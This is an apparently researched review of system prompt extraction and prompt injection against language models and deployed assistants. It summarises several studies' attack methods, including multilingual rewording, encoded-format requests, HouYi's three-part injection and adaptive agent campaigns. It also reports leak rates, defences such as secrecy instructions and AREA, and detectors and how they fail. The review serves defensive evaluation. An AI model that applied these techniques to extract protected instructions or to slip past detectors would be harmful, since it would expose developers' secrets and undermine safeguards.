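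These percentages are hard to interpret because a similarity of zero is not a realistic baseline. Even two unrelated descriptions of AI assistants have a good deal in common. If a reply that leaks nothing scored 0.5, for example, the undefended models would be 0.219 above that level and the models with the long instruction 0.087 above it, a reduction of 60%. With the short instruction, the reduction would be about 20%. Every score stayed above 0.5, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that attackers can still learn a substantial amount, but that conclusion also depends on what a reply that leaks nothing would score.

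The test prompts make this problem worse. The researchers built them from their earlier extractions, so the prompts contain the same general statements about helpfulness, safety and honesty. A model could match much of the text by describing its training, without revealing anything from the prompt.

An earlier version of the test planted secrets in the prompts, such as passwords for software services. Zheng and colleagues dropped the secrets because they were impractical to extract and, the researchers thought, rarely appear in real system prompts. The secrets were the part of the test that a model could not have guessed. Ten months later, Nevan used a planted secret as its only measure, and at least two of the same four models revealed it.

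### Nevan's secret code

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues gave every model the same short system prompt, which contained a random code of 16 letters and digits and an instruction never to reveal it in any form. An attack succeeded only if the exact code appeared in a reply. A model that had not read the code would have about one chance in 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> of producing it.

The attacker was OpenCode, a coding agent running on the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model, and a researcher steered it through a chat window. The agent could reach its targets only through a local server. The server inserted the system prompt, checked each reply for the code, and replaced the code with a marker before passing the reply on. The agent therefore learned whether an attack had worked but was not supposed to see the code.

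The server masked only exact copies of the code, so a reply containing an encoded copy could have revealed it to the agent. Every model had the same code, so if the agent had then included it in a later message, a model that merely repeated the message would have counted as a success. The researcher reviewed the transcripts and found no captures that relied on forbidden files, but giving each model a different code would have been a simpler safeguard than this review.

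The researchers took their targets from OpenRouter's catalogue as it stood on 6 October 2026. They removed duplicates and models that did not offer interactive chat, which left 363 entries. These ranged from leading commercial models to small ones that hobbyists had adapted for role-play. Most published contests and benchmarks of this kind cover ten models or fewer.

Nevan's library could grow during the campaign, unlike JustAsk's. The researchers specified some techniques at the start and later told the agent to read the research literature and write its own notes on others. A model left the queue as soon as it revealed the code, so each stage included only the models that had resisted so far.

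| Stage | Models that revealed the code |
|---|---|
| Sweeps with prepared techniques | 234 |
| Techniques the agent took from the literature | 2 |
| Agent working alone for about five and a half hours | 59 |
| Researcher steering the agent, one target at a time | 1 |
| Total | 296 |

Prepared techniques produced 79% of the captures, so much of the result did not need an agent that adapts. Working alone, the agent still got the code from 59 of the 110 text models that remained at that point. Fifty of those captures came from requests to translate, adapt or reword the instructions in another language, a variation on techniques the campaign had already used. Some of the 59 models might also have revealed the code if the researchers had repeated the earlier attempts. Persistence yielded little in the last stage, when about 2,700 conversations produced a single capture.

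### Two ways to calculate the rate

Of the 363 models, 296 revealed the code, 50 answered but did not reveal it, and 17 could not be tested. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues called the 50 "pending" and discarded the 17, which included audio models, withdrawn models and some that required proof of age. The capture rate is 81.5% (296/363) for the whole catalogue and 85.5% (296/346) without the discarded models. The second figure better describes the models that Nevan tested.

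The agent also got the code from four models released after the freeze. The researchers rightly leave these four out of both figures, because the agent looked for new targets after the remaining models had proved difficult.

Neither rate is strong evidence about the newest leading models. About half of the pending models are OpenAI's, including every version in the catalogue from GPT-5.5 onwards. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 are also pending. The catalogue counts each of these once, as it does much older models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a catalogue with fewer old and small models would probably have produced a lower rate. The rate is also not weighted by how many people use each model.

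The results also don't show which techniques work best. Of the 300 captures, including the four late ones, 170 involved a language other than English. 119 of those involved French, but the campaign tried French first. Suppose two techniques each work on 60 of 100 models, and 45 of those models are the same. The technique tried first gets credit for 60 models, and the other gets credit only for the 15 where the first failed. To compare them fairly, a tester would have to try both on every model several times.

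### What one capture shows

A capture shows that, in at least one conversation, a model followed a user's request and revealed something the developer had explicitly told it to protect in the system prompt. That is enough reason for a developer not to put a password in that model's system prompt.

A capture does not show how often the model would fail. A model that reveals the code in every conversation adds one to Nevan's total, and so does a model that reveals it in one conversation out of 50. A capture also gives no information about other models, even those from the same company, or about whether the model would produce harmful content.

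A model might also guard a credit card number or a medical record more carefully than the code, which was a string of characters with no stated purpose. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues did not test this but suggest it for later work. A model that revealed the code would not necessarily reveal the rest of its system prompt, although some of the techniques asked for it.

If a model did not reveal the code, the evidence is even weaker, because the model was tested only against the techniques the agent happened to try, with one system prompt and one kind of secret. The pending models faced many more attempts than most of the others, so their resistance is stronger evidence, but a new technique could still succeed.

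### Consistency and planted secrets as evidence

| | JustAsk | Nevan |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 41 models and Claude Code | 363 models |
| Real prompt | Mostly unknown | Known for every model |
| Library | 28 fixed entries | Prepared techniques, then additions by the agent |
| Test for success | Average similarity of at least 0.7 | Exact 16-character code |
| Likely false success | Answers that agree on general or invented instructions | Almost none |
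| Likely missed leak | Real extracts that cover different parts of a prompt | Partial, encoded or paraphrased secrets |
| Reported successes | 41 | 296 |

Nevan's result is much stronger evidence that models leak, because a match with the code has only one plausible explanation. But its test is narrow, and a partial leak from one of the pending models during the campaign did not count.

Other studies show that an exact-match test can miss leaks. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number, but statistical decoders detected information about it in their output. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave five leading models a secret word to keep out of their writing. The word never appeared, but the themes and settings of the models' stories revealed it at rates of up to 79%. When told more firmly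 to hide the word, some models avoided its subject so thoroughly that the avoidance was detectable. The effect disappeared in short jokes.

This second kind of leak would matter more for a real system prompt than for Nevan's test, which uses a random code that has no themes. If a recipe assistant has a confidential instruction to promote one brand of stock, a user might infer this from its recipes without seeing the instruction.

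Consistency still helps outsiders who cannot see the real prompt, but developers testing their own application have better options. They could plant a few odd, harmless rules in a test copy, such as recommending lentils on Tuesdays, and have a judge look for those rules in any wording. A general description of a helpful assistant would not count as a leak. Asking the same questions of a copy without the rules would show how often the judge wrongly reports a leak.

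## Prompt leakage in 1,200 deployed applications

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) reports that 1,064 of 1,200 public applications (88.7%) leaked when sent known extraction attacks. Nevan's researchers could plant a secret in every system prompt because they wrote the prompts themselves. Yang, Zeng and colleagues could not do this with other developers' products, so they had to judge leaks from outside.

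### How the study chose and queried applications

The researchers took 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The GPT Store and Poe mainly host assistants built around a system prompt. On the other four, developers can also add tools and workflows (set sequences of steps). The researchers chose applications on each platform that varied in popularity, function and category.

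The attacks came from two public GitHub collections that also hold leaked system prompts, so anyone could have run the same test. A program sent each query to each application ten times and saved every reply for people to check.

If a developer had given contact details, the researchers confirmed a leak by asking the developer whether the text was the real prompt. Otherwise, they required at least seven of the ten answers to one query to contain the suspected prompt with consistent meaning. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree that the application had leaked.

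| Platform | Leaks among 200 applications | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |
| Total | 1,064 of 1,200 | 88.7% |

Yang and colleagues replaced the platforms' names with letters, so readers cannot tell whether assistants built around a prompt leaked more than those with tools. The difference between platforms D and F is hard to explain by chance, but C and F differ by only one application. The total weights each platform equally regardless of size, so it does not estimate the leak rate for all applications on the six platforms.

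### What ten similar answers can prove

The researchers contacted 368 developers directly but do not report how many confirmed a leak. Even if every developer confirmed one, and each had one application in the sample, the only evidence for about two-thirds of the 1,064 leaks would be consistency and human review.

As with JustAsk, consistent answers may not come from a system prompt. Suppose the recipe assistant's public page calls it a friendly guide to vegetarian cooking. If the model can read that description and repeats it ten times, the answers agree but reveal only what visitors can already see. Repeating one query is also a weaker check than JustAsk's comparison of answers to different queries, because a leading question can produce the same made-up answer every time.

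Web search is another possible source. In July 2025, Willison relayed a report in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of xAI's model, would not show its system prompt. Another user then got it to print one, which suggested that the apparent refusal was a display fault. But Willison noted that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. Ten answers obtained that way would match each other but still be copies of another model's instructions.

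The evidence of leakage is better here than for most of JustAsk's targets, because applications on these platforms normally have a developer-written system prompt to leak. Some replies also contained details that a model could hardly have guessed, such as an access key that the developer later cancelled. A model could more easily have guessed a vague description of an assistant's role. The study does not say how much of a prompt a reply had to reveal to count as a leak, so the 1,064 leaks may range from complete copies to partial summaries.

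The seven-in-ten rule can also miss real leaks. If tries are independent, an application that reveals its prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of doing so at least seven times in ten, yet an attacker who asked ten times would almost certainly get the prompt. The reported rate could be too low because it misses applications that leak intermittently, or too high because it counts applications whose answers agree for some other reason.

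Researchers could measure these errors by setting up their own applications with known system prompts on each platform and running the same queries. LeakBench, a benchmark in the same paper, uses known prompts but tests open models outside the platforms.

### What the leaked prompts contained

The table gives the share of leaking applications that exposed each kind of information, with approximate numbers calculated from the percentages.

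| Content | Share | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool names and parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as keys and private addresses for services | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal safety instructions | 0.8% | 8 or 9 |

The last five shares add up to 15.1%, so about 85% of the leaks exposed only task logic, meaning what the assistant is for and which rules it follows. That share is higher if any application appears in more than one of these rows.

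The most direct harm came from access secrets. One popular travel planner had a key for Amap, a mapping service, in its system prompt. Anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service through the developer's account. The personal data included developers' phone numbers and home addresses. The internal safety instructions came mainly from platform A and described how the underlying model should recognise jailbreaks and injections. Knowing these instructions could help an attacker avoid detection.

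Workflow details in a leaked prompt can help with a later attack. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, in which an attacker could use information from the leaked prompt to find and misuse a poorly protected tool and obtain confidential configuration files. Hiding the prompt would have made the attack harder to plan, but the tool would still have been poorly protected.

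Yang and colleagues also say that leaked task logic would let an attacker clone an application, but they did not build any clones to test this. A copied prompt might reproduce most of a simple writing assistant, but it would reproduce much less of an application that depends on private data or its own tools.

### Applications that asked for secrecy

About 52% of the leaking applications, or roughly 553, had system prompts that told the model to keep its instructions private, so such an instruction does not guarantee secrecy. This figure is not enough to determine whether the instruction helps, because outsiders cannot read the prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak. The leak rates with and without the instruction depend heavily on how many of those 136 had it.

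| Of the 136 that did not leak, those with a secrecy instruction | Leak rate with the instruction | Leak rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 100% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 79% |

The 52% figure could arise whether the instruction helps, does nothing or makes leakage more likely. Even a fair count would not show which, since developers who ask for secrecy may also write longer prompts or protect their applications in other ways. A fairer test is to run the same prompt with and without the instruction, as JustAsk did.

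### HouYi's 36 applications

How success is defined matters even more in an earlier test of commercial applications. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) first tried existing injection attacks on ten products. The attacks partly succeeded on only two. Some products analysed the user's text instead of following it as a request. Others required a strict format, or took so many steps that the reply never appeared.

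The researchers then built HouYi, a program that uses a language model to infer an application's purpose from its normal replies and builds an input in three parts. The first part resembles an ordinary request, the second makes the earlier context seem finished, and the third contains the attacker's goal. The test is adaptive because HouYi changes the first two parts after a failure and tries again.

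HouYi succeeded against 31 of 36 applications (86.1%), but success meant achieving any of five goals, including leaking the prompt and making the application write unrelated code or add a phrase to its reply. The detailed results show prompt leaks in 13 applications. Liu, Deng and colleagues marked leakage as not applicable for another 18, explaining that some applications had no conventional system prompt. The leak rate is therefore 36% of all the applications tested, or 100% of those with a recorded result on leakage.

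They also warn that an extracted prompt may be made up, and asked vendors to check their findings. Ten vendors confirmed a vulnerability, and nine of them had applications among the 13 with leaks. One was Writesonic, a writing assistant whose developers confirmed both the leak and its possible consequences.

To test one of those consequences, the researchers built a copy of Writesonic's assistant from the leaked prompt and found that its answers closely resembled the original's. In their published example, they asked for the location of the US capital, a question almost any assistant would answer similarly. Questions that depended on rules specific to the prompt would have been a better test. One such rule told the assistant to present the company's products as the best choice whenever a user asked for a comparison. Customers might reasonably want to know about that rule, even if the company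 would prefer to keep it private.

The study's estimate of financial harm concerns instruction override, not leakage. Parea, a free tool for improving prompts, could be made to do other work at its developer's expense. At the maximum rate of 90,000 tokens a minute and a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, a full day of nonstop misuse would cost $259.20, assuming nobody at the company noticed.

### Almost 15,000 custom GPTs, or fewer

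Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger sample in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*. They drew 16,717 custom GPTs at random from a dataset of 349,000, of which 14,904 were still available. A program sent each available GPT an extraction request and recorded whether it was vulnerable. The leak rate is 92.20% in the abstract and 92.90% in the rest of the paper.

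The paper's counts for each category suggest that the extraction test covered far fewer than 14,904 GPTs. The counts add up to 4,318 leaks, and the percentages beside them imply that about 4,648 GPTs were tested, which gives a leak rate of 92.90%. Most of the difference appears to come from two of the nine categories, "Other" and "None", from which the researchers tested only 200 GPTs each, chosen partly by popularity.

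A sample of 4,648 is still large, but the study's method of identifying leaks is a greater concern. Ogundoyin and colleagues describe no comparison with real prompts, so their count could include invented prompts or small fragments of real ones. They also used only one extraction request, so the count could miss GPTs that would have revealed their prompts in response to a different request.

Eight OpenAI models were tested without customisation, and none leaked. These models had no developer's prompt to reveal, so the result does not show that customisation weakens a model's protection.

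| Study | Applications tested for leakage | Leaks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Deng and colleagues | 36 | 13 (36%) | Manual checks; some vendors confirmed |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | About 4,648 | 4,318 (92.9%) | One request, marked yes or no |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,200 | 1,064 (88.7%) | Developers, or seven of ten answers and two reviewers |

These studies used different applications, attacks and definitions, so their figures do not form a trend. The two larger studies both found that leaks are common on platforms where almost anyone can publish an assistant. They provide less evidence about applications that a company builds and tests with its own security staff.

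### Whether a leak is a vulnerability

Many developers regard a system prompt as property. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (2023) warned that someone who extracted a custom GPT's prompt and the files uploaded to it could copy the GPT and claim to own it. Yang and colleagues describe system prompts as a critical form of intellectual property. On this view, a leak can harm a developer even if the prompt contains no password.

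OWASP lists leakage among its main risks for language model applications. But according to Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, the list's 2025 edition said that a system prompt should not be treated as a secret or a security control. The current edition, which OWASP (2026) published on 3 August, moves the entry from seventh place to eighth and renames it "hidden context exposure". According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the new name covers any hidden text an attacker can read back, not only the system prompt.

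The advice has stayed much the same. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the new entry, tells developers to assume that users can discover everything in the context, to keep credentials elsewhere, and to enforce access rules in ordinary software. The guide rates a leak's severity by what it exposes, from informational to critical.

By that standard, the 17 or so applications that exposed access secrets had a serious problem, while many leaks of task logic alone would be minor. But task logic can matter too, as in SecureFlag's example of a support chatbot whose system prompt contains the code for premium customers. If the chatbot accepts the code as proof, an attacker who learns it could pose as a premium customer. Checking the customer's account outside the model would prevent this even if the prompt leaked.

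OWASP's advice addresses security but leaves the commercial problem largely unsolved. A developer can move a password out of the system prompt, but the instructions that make the assistant useful must stay there if the model has to read them. A leak that a security team would call informational may therefore harm someone who sells a carefully worded prompt.

All six platforms acknowledged the reports from Yang and colleagues, but only Alibaba and Baidu assigned a formal severity. Both rated the problem as a medium-severity vulnerability and gave bounty acknowledgements. Yang and colleagues cite OpenAI's bug bounty policy, in which OpenAI says that model safety issues do not fit well in a bug bounty programme because they are not separate bugs that a company can fix directly. This is a reason to handle leaks through another process, but it does not show that leaks are harmless.

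Many of the developers who replied to the researchers were surprised that users could extract their prompts. Some then removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys, which suggests that OWASP's advice had not reached everyone who builds these applications.

### Published prompts and public collections

Some companies publish system prompts themselves. Anthropic's archive of prompts for its Claude chat applications goes back to July 2024. xAI posts Grok's prompts on GitHub by hand, a process that Willison considered inadequate. Mistral includes the prompts for its coding agent, Vibe, in the agent's open-source code. Extracting the published prompts from these products reveals little, but a leak could still expose retrieved documents or a user's stored data.

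OpenAI's practice has varied between products. When it released a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for the system prompt in several ways and got the same text each time. He concluded that the text was probably genuine and that OpenAI had mostly stopped trying to block such requests. The following month, he found signs of a hidden prompt in the GPT-5 API, because the model could give the current date even when he supplied a different system prompt. It was hard to get GPT-5 to reveal the hidden text. Willison argued that developers should be able to see everything the model is given, since hidden instructions can affect the applications they build.

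Some people publish prompts that companies have not released. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe GitHub collections of prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, including details of their tools. The collections have over 137,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. Yang and colleagues kept the prompts they extracted private and planned to delete them after telling the developers and platforms. If a published prompt contains a key or a home address, that information can keep spreading long after the developer has removed it from the application.

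Testers can take both attacks and realistic system prompts from these collections, and can use the system prompts as Raccoon used those of custom GPTs. The collections are less reliable for checking a new leak from the product, because the vendor may have changed the prompt since someone extracted it. A dated official archive is better for that purpose, but a model with web access might find the published copy.

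## Defences built and tested with known attacks

About half of the leaking applications that Yang and colleagues found already told the model to keep its instructions private. Developers who want stronger protection can reword the system prompt, screen requests or replies, or change how the model processes its instructions. They usually build and test these defences with published attacks, so a good result may not hold for other attacks. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some protection carries over to other attacks, but much less when a defence relies on the wording of the attacks used to build it.

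### Seven defences tested for leakage and usefulness

Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to test whether a defence stops leaks and whether the application still works. It has 50 system prompts from public collections, 200 attacks for each of three open models, and about 5,000 ordinary requests. The attacks come from security communities, from published techniques used alone or in combination, and from an optimisation program.

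The researchers tested seven defences of three kinds. Four add protective wording to the system prompt. PromptKeeper checks each reply for signs of a leak. PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the text of the system prompt with learned numbers that are meant to have the same effect on the model, which leaves little readable text to copy.

A language model scored each reply to an attack from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it revealed. It also rated answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 10 for quality and for consistency with the undefended application. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two rows come from a later test on the same benchmark.

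| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 | 6.88 |
| Repeated Prefix | 5.63 | 7.42 | 7.03 |
| Fake Prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| Only Local Lookup | 7.09 | 7.59 | 6.66 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| Secrecy instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
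| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The four wording defences kept the answers useful but allowed heavy leakage. PromptObfuscation and SysVec stopped most leaks but made the answers worse. They learn what a system prompt does from a limited set of examples, so they can lose a rule that those examples never trigger. SysVec would have ranked first on this model if only leakage had been tested. PromptKeeper did better on the other two models, with leakage scores of about 2.5, but answer quality there fell to between 4 and 4.5. It relies on harmless replies being fairly similar statistically, but replies to open-ended requests vary too much.

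### Attention drift and the AREA defence

Yang and colleagues then looked for the reason that secrecy instructions fail. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes. The researchers compared the average weight on the secrecy instruction, A<sub>def</sub>, with the average weight on the attacker's request, A<sub>adv</sub>:

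defence attention ratio = A<sub>def</sub> / (A<sub>def</sub> + A<sub>adv</sub>).

A ratio of 0.5 means equal attention. Across 200,000 tests per model, successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, often from the first token of the reply. The researchers call this attention drift and trace it to a small difference in how well the two texts match what the model is about to write. The model turns these match scores into weights with an exponential function, so a token that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

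This is a correlation, and a model about to obey a request might attend to it more anyway. The researchers' defence, AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring), tests the idea more directly. It keeps the system prompt and adds a soft prompt after the secrecy instruction. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned numbers that the model reads like tokens but that need not match any words. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts these numbers to draw attention back to the secrecy instruction, produce a set refusal when someone attacks, and keep ordinary answers close to the originals.

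Leakage on the three models ranged from 4.7 to 6.1 with a secrecy instruction alone and from 1.4 to 2.1 with AREA. The researchers also combined protection and usefulness into one score from 0 to 1. AREA scored 0.67 to 0.77, while no other defence scored above 0.62. Training AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for PromptObfuscation and SysVec. The combined score gives equal weight to secrecy and usefulness, so a developer who cared mainly about secrecy might still choose SysVec. The gains don't prove that attention drift caused the leakage, because AREA also trains the model to refuse.

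AREA's training used only 20 attacks, so its results on LeakBench's larger and more varied set are evidence that its protection extends to other attacks. It also remained effective against four kinds of attack designed with knowledge of how it works, with leakage of at most 1.34.

A harder test used a language model to rewrite attacks over many rounds, keeping the versions that drew replies closest to the real system prompt. After 90 rounds, the replies reached a semantic similarity to the prompt of about 0.67, about the same as on the fixed benchmark when the only defence was an instruction to keep the prompt secret. Most of these leaks were paraphrases. A real attacker could not compare replies with the hidden prompt, so this result is closer to a worst case than to what would happen in a real attack. Giving less weight to usefulness in training restored some of the protection.

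### Requests for the prompt in another form

In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested a simple change to a known attack, asking for the system prompt in another representation instead of directly. They wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that every model protected against direct requests. After checking that each model could produce a given representation with harmless text, they asked for the 46 prompts in that representation. A test using only direct requests would have found no leaks in these 46 prompts.

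The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, received the real system prompt, the request and the reply, and output only "leakage" or "no leakage". Fragments, paraphrases, encoded copies and anything that could help reconstruct the prompt all counted as leakage, so a reply that revealed one rule was scored the same as a complete copy. The researchers checked a random sample by hand but don't report how often they agreed with the judge.

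As a defence, the researchers had a reasoning model rewrite each system prompt once, before use. The new version replaced a loose request for confidentiality with explicit rules, specified when to refuse, and gave these rules priority over a user's formatting instructions. The researchers then repeated the same attacks. The table averages the published rates for 13 representations over seven models.

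| Representation | Leaks before rewriting | Leaks after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data | 68% | 28% |
| Logs and configuration files | 49% | 14% |
| Altered characters | 28% | 8% |
| Symbol codes | 10% | 2% |

These averages are lower than some in the paper. For four of the models, the paper's figure for structured data is higher than the rate for any single format listed, so that figure probably counts a success if any format worked. The rates for the other three models are also consistent with totals of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46.

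Rewriting the prompts clearly helped most models, but LLaMA-3-8B still leaked 57% of the time when asked for structured data, and its leak rate for altered characters rose slightly. Sahu and colleagues describe the new rules as general, although one of the rules' aims is to make models refuse requests to transform protected text, which is the attack being tested. They also found that changing a single word in a request could noticeably change the leak rate, so their before-and-after comparison, which used one fixed set of requests, could give different rates with a slightly different set. They do not report testing whether the rewritten prompts made the assistants less useful.

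### Good results against a few fixed attacks

In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) tested three simple defences: an added secrecy instruction, a "sandwich" of instructions before and after the system prompt, and a filter on replies. Without a defence, their attacks extracted 29% to 80% of GPT-4.1's system prompts, depending on the attack and dataset. With any of the three defences, the rate was between 0% and 2%.

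However, Das and colleagues used only three attack designs and did not adapt them to the defences. They also counted an attack as successful only if the leaked text had a similarity of at least 0.9 to the real prompt, so many partial leaks would have counted as failed attacks. The results for the secrecy instruction are the same for all three attacks in every test, which is unlikely if the researchers measured each attack separately.

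In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested a sandwich defence against two programs that refine their attacks. Llama 3.2 revealed the whole system prompt word for word in 61% of cases against one program and 81% against the other. Das and colleagues had reported a rate of at most 5% for a sandwich defence on Llama 3. The two studies used different versions of Llama and put the protective instructions in different places, so the difference in attacks may not explain the whole gap.

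*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attackers defeat many defences that pass static tests. One likely reason is that attackers who know about a defence write differently, as the heavier use of disguise and false formatting in LLMail-Inject suggests.

### Testing a detector on attacks it has not seen

A detector is meant to recognise an attack before the model answers. If developers train and test it on variations of the same attacks, it can score well by matching their wording. An in-distribution test uses new examples of the kinds seen in training, while a held-out test uses attacks that have no variations in the training data.

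*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses both to evaluate a detector called LeakGauge. After the user's message, LeakGauge adds a short sentence, written as if by the model, announcing that it will reveal its system prompt. It then measures the probability the model assigns to each token of that sentence, without generating a reply. The announcement is a more likely continuation of an attack than of an ordinary question. A very small neural network turns the probabilities into a risk score.

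The researchers used 83 attack templates from Raccoon and LeakDojo and 212 system prompts, and set aside 30% of each. They compared LeakGauge with two alternatives. One measured the probabilities of the last 20 tokens of the input, and the other used the opening words of the real system prompt in place of the announcement. The scores below are averages over 11 models. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random attack as riskier than a random harmless message, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

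| Text measured | Known attacks and prompts | New prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the input | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.764 | 0.753 |
| Opening of the system prompt | 0.934 | 0.916 | 0.902 | 0.894 |
| Announcement of a leak | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.966 |

The first alternative beat the second on known attacks but did far worse on new ones. On Llama-4-Scout, its score fell from 0.983 to 0.557, hardly better than guessing. New system prompts barely affected its score, so a developer who held out only system prompts for testing would not have noticed the problem.

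LeakGauge performed almost as well on new attacks, probably because its sentence is about the attacker's goal rather than the wording of the attack. But the held-out templates came from the same two collections as the training templates. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues trained on Raccoon and tested on LeakDojo. At a 5% false-alarm rate, LeakGauge caught 96% of attacks. PromptGuard-2, a classifier that reads only the message, caught 33% as supplied and 85% after further training on Raccoon.

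The harmless messages in the main system prompt tests were ordinary factual questions, which look very different from extraction attempts. A question about how system prompts work would be a harder case. LeakGauge also needs token probabilities from the model, so developers can use it only where the provider makes them available.

### Harmless messages in a suspicious conversation

Some attacks never contain a message that looks clearly malicious. A user might ask whether an assistant follows guidelines, and later ask for more precise wording. Either could be an ordinary request for clarification. The purpose becomes clearer if the user keeps asking about the same hidden text in different ways, but a detector that checks one message at a time cannot detect that pattern.

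AdvGuard, the detector that Nayan and colleagues built, first checks each message on its own. It also links the message to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Repeated attempts to extract the same text therefore produce a large, closely linked group, and a statistical test picks out unusually large groups. Someone editing a letter may also send many similar messages, so a neural network then examines the pattern of links to distinguish such cases from attacks.

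On three sets of multi-turn conversations mixed with attacks, the single-message check caught 69% of attacks, and adding the conversation history raised this to 100%. On WildChat, the most varied set, the false-alarm rate fell from 18.3% to 6.7% with the statistical test and to 3.2% with the neural network. The benefit depends on the attacks. In another test, where more of the requests were explicit, the single-message check caught at least 95% of attacks.

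When the researchers left one of four attack families out of training, AdvGuard still caught 99.98% of the held-out attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, all four families can generate many related messages, which is the feature AdvGuard looks for, so the held-out attacks were not new in that respect. AdvGuard examines a group of messages only once it reaches 30, so it could miss attacks that succeed sooner, and JustAsk reported success on the first attempt for most models. An attacker could also spread messages over several accounts, a case the study excludes.

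### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

Harmless messages can also differ from those a detector was trained on. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on harmless text that resembles an attack, as well as on disguised attacks, new subjects and new formats. The harmless texts included 872 prompts about security and instructions from public collections, and 600 that the researchers wrote.

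Their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988 on the ordinary test but blocked 31% of the harmless public prompts and 48% of the written ones. Raising the cut-off for an alarm would not have solved this, because the detector assigned high confidence to most of its mistakes. Even at the best cut-off that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, it blocked an average of 23% of the public prompts.

Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless but attack-like examples to the training data. The false-alarm rate on the researchers' own prompts fell from 48% to 0.1%, but on the public prompts it stayed at 31%. The new examples resembled the researchers' prompts much more than the public ones, so testing on the researchers' prompts alone would have missed the remaining false alarms.

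Changes of subject caused different errors in different detectors. One caught only 44% of attacks phrased in programming vocabulary, while another blocked 25% of harmless legal texts. Changes of format were a bigger problem. When the researchers put harmless prompts into unfamiliar formats, their best detector blocked 81% of them, although the wording of these prompts already made them hard to classify.

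### When false alarms outnumber attacks

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. If a share π of messages are attacks, and a detector catches a share r of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless messages, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose an email assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A detector that catches 98% of attacks and flags 1.3% of harmless messages would raise 98 correct alarms and about 1,299 false ones, so only 7% of its alarms would be real.

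Shire and Kim calculated that, at this attack rate, the same 7% of their best detector's alarms would be real. If one message in ten were an attack, 89% of its alarms would be real. Many test sets contain about as many attacks as harmless messages, which makes a detector's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in practice. At the 5% false-alarm rate in the LeakGauge comparison, the 100,000 messages would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms.

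The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the defence responds. Asking the user to rephrase is a small inconvenience, but AdvGuard refuses all later messages in the session, so one false alarm can end a legitimate conversation.

### Fixed libraries as regression tests

A regression test checks that a change to a system has not brought back an old fault or caused a new one. Static libraries suit regression testing because their attacks stay the same. After editing the system prompt, updating the model or retraining a detector, a developer can rerun the same attacks to see whether the application now fails where it used to pass. A new adaptive run would use different attacks, so a different result could come from either the attacks or the change to the system.

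Comparing the results of individual attacks is more useful than comparing totals. If six of 200 saved attacks succeed before a change and six succeed after it, the attack success rate is 3% both times, but the change may have fixed three weaknesses and introduced three others. Since models' answers vary, the developer should rerun the six attacks whose results changed several times before drawing a conclusion.

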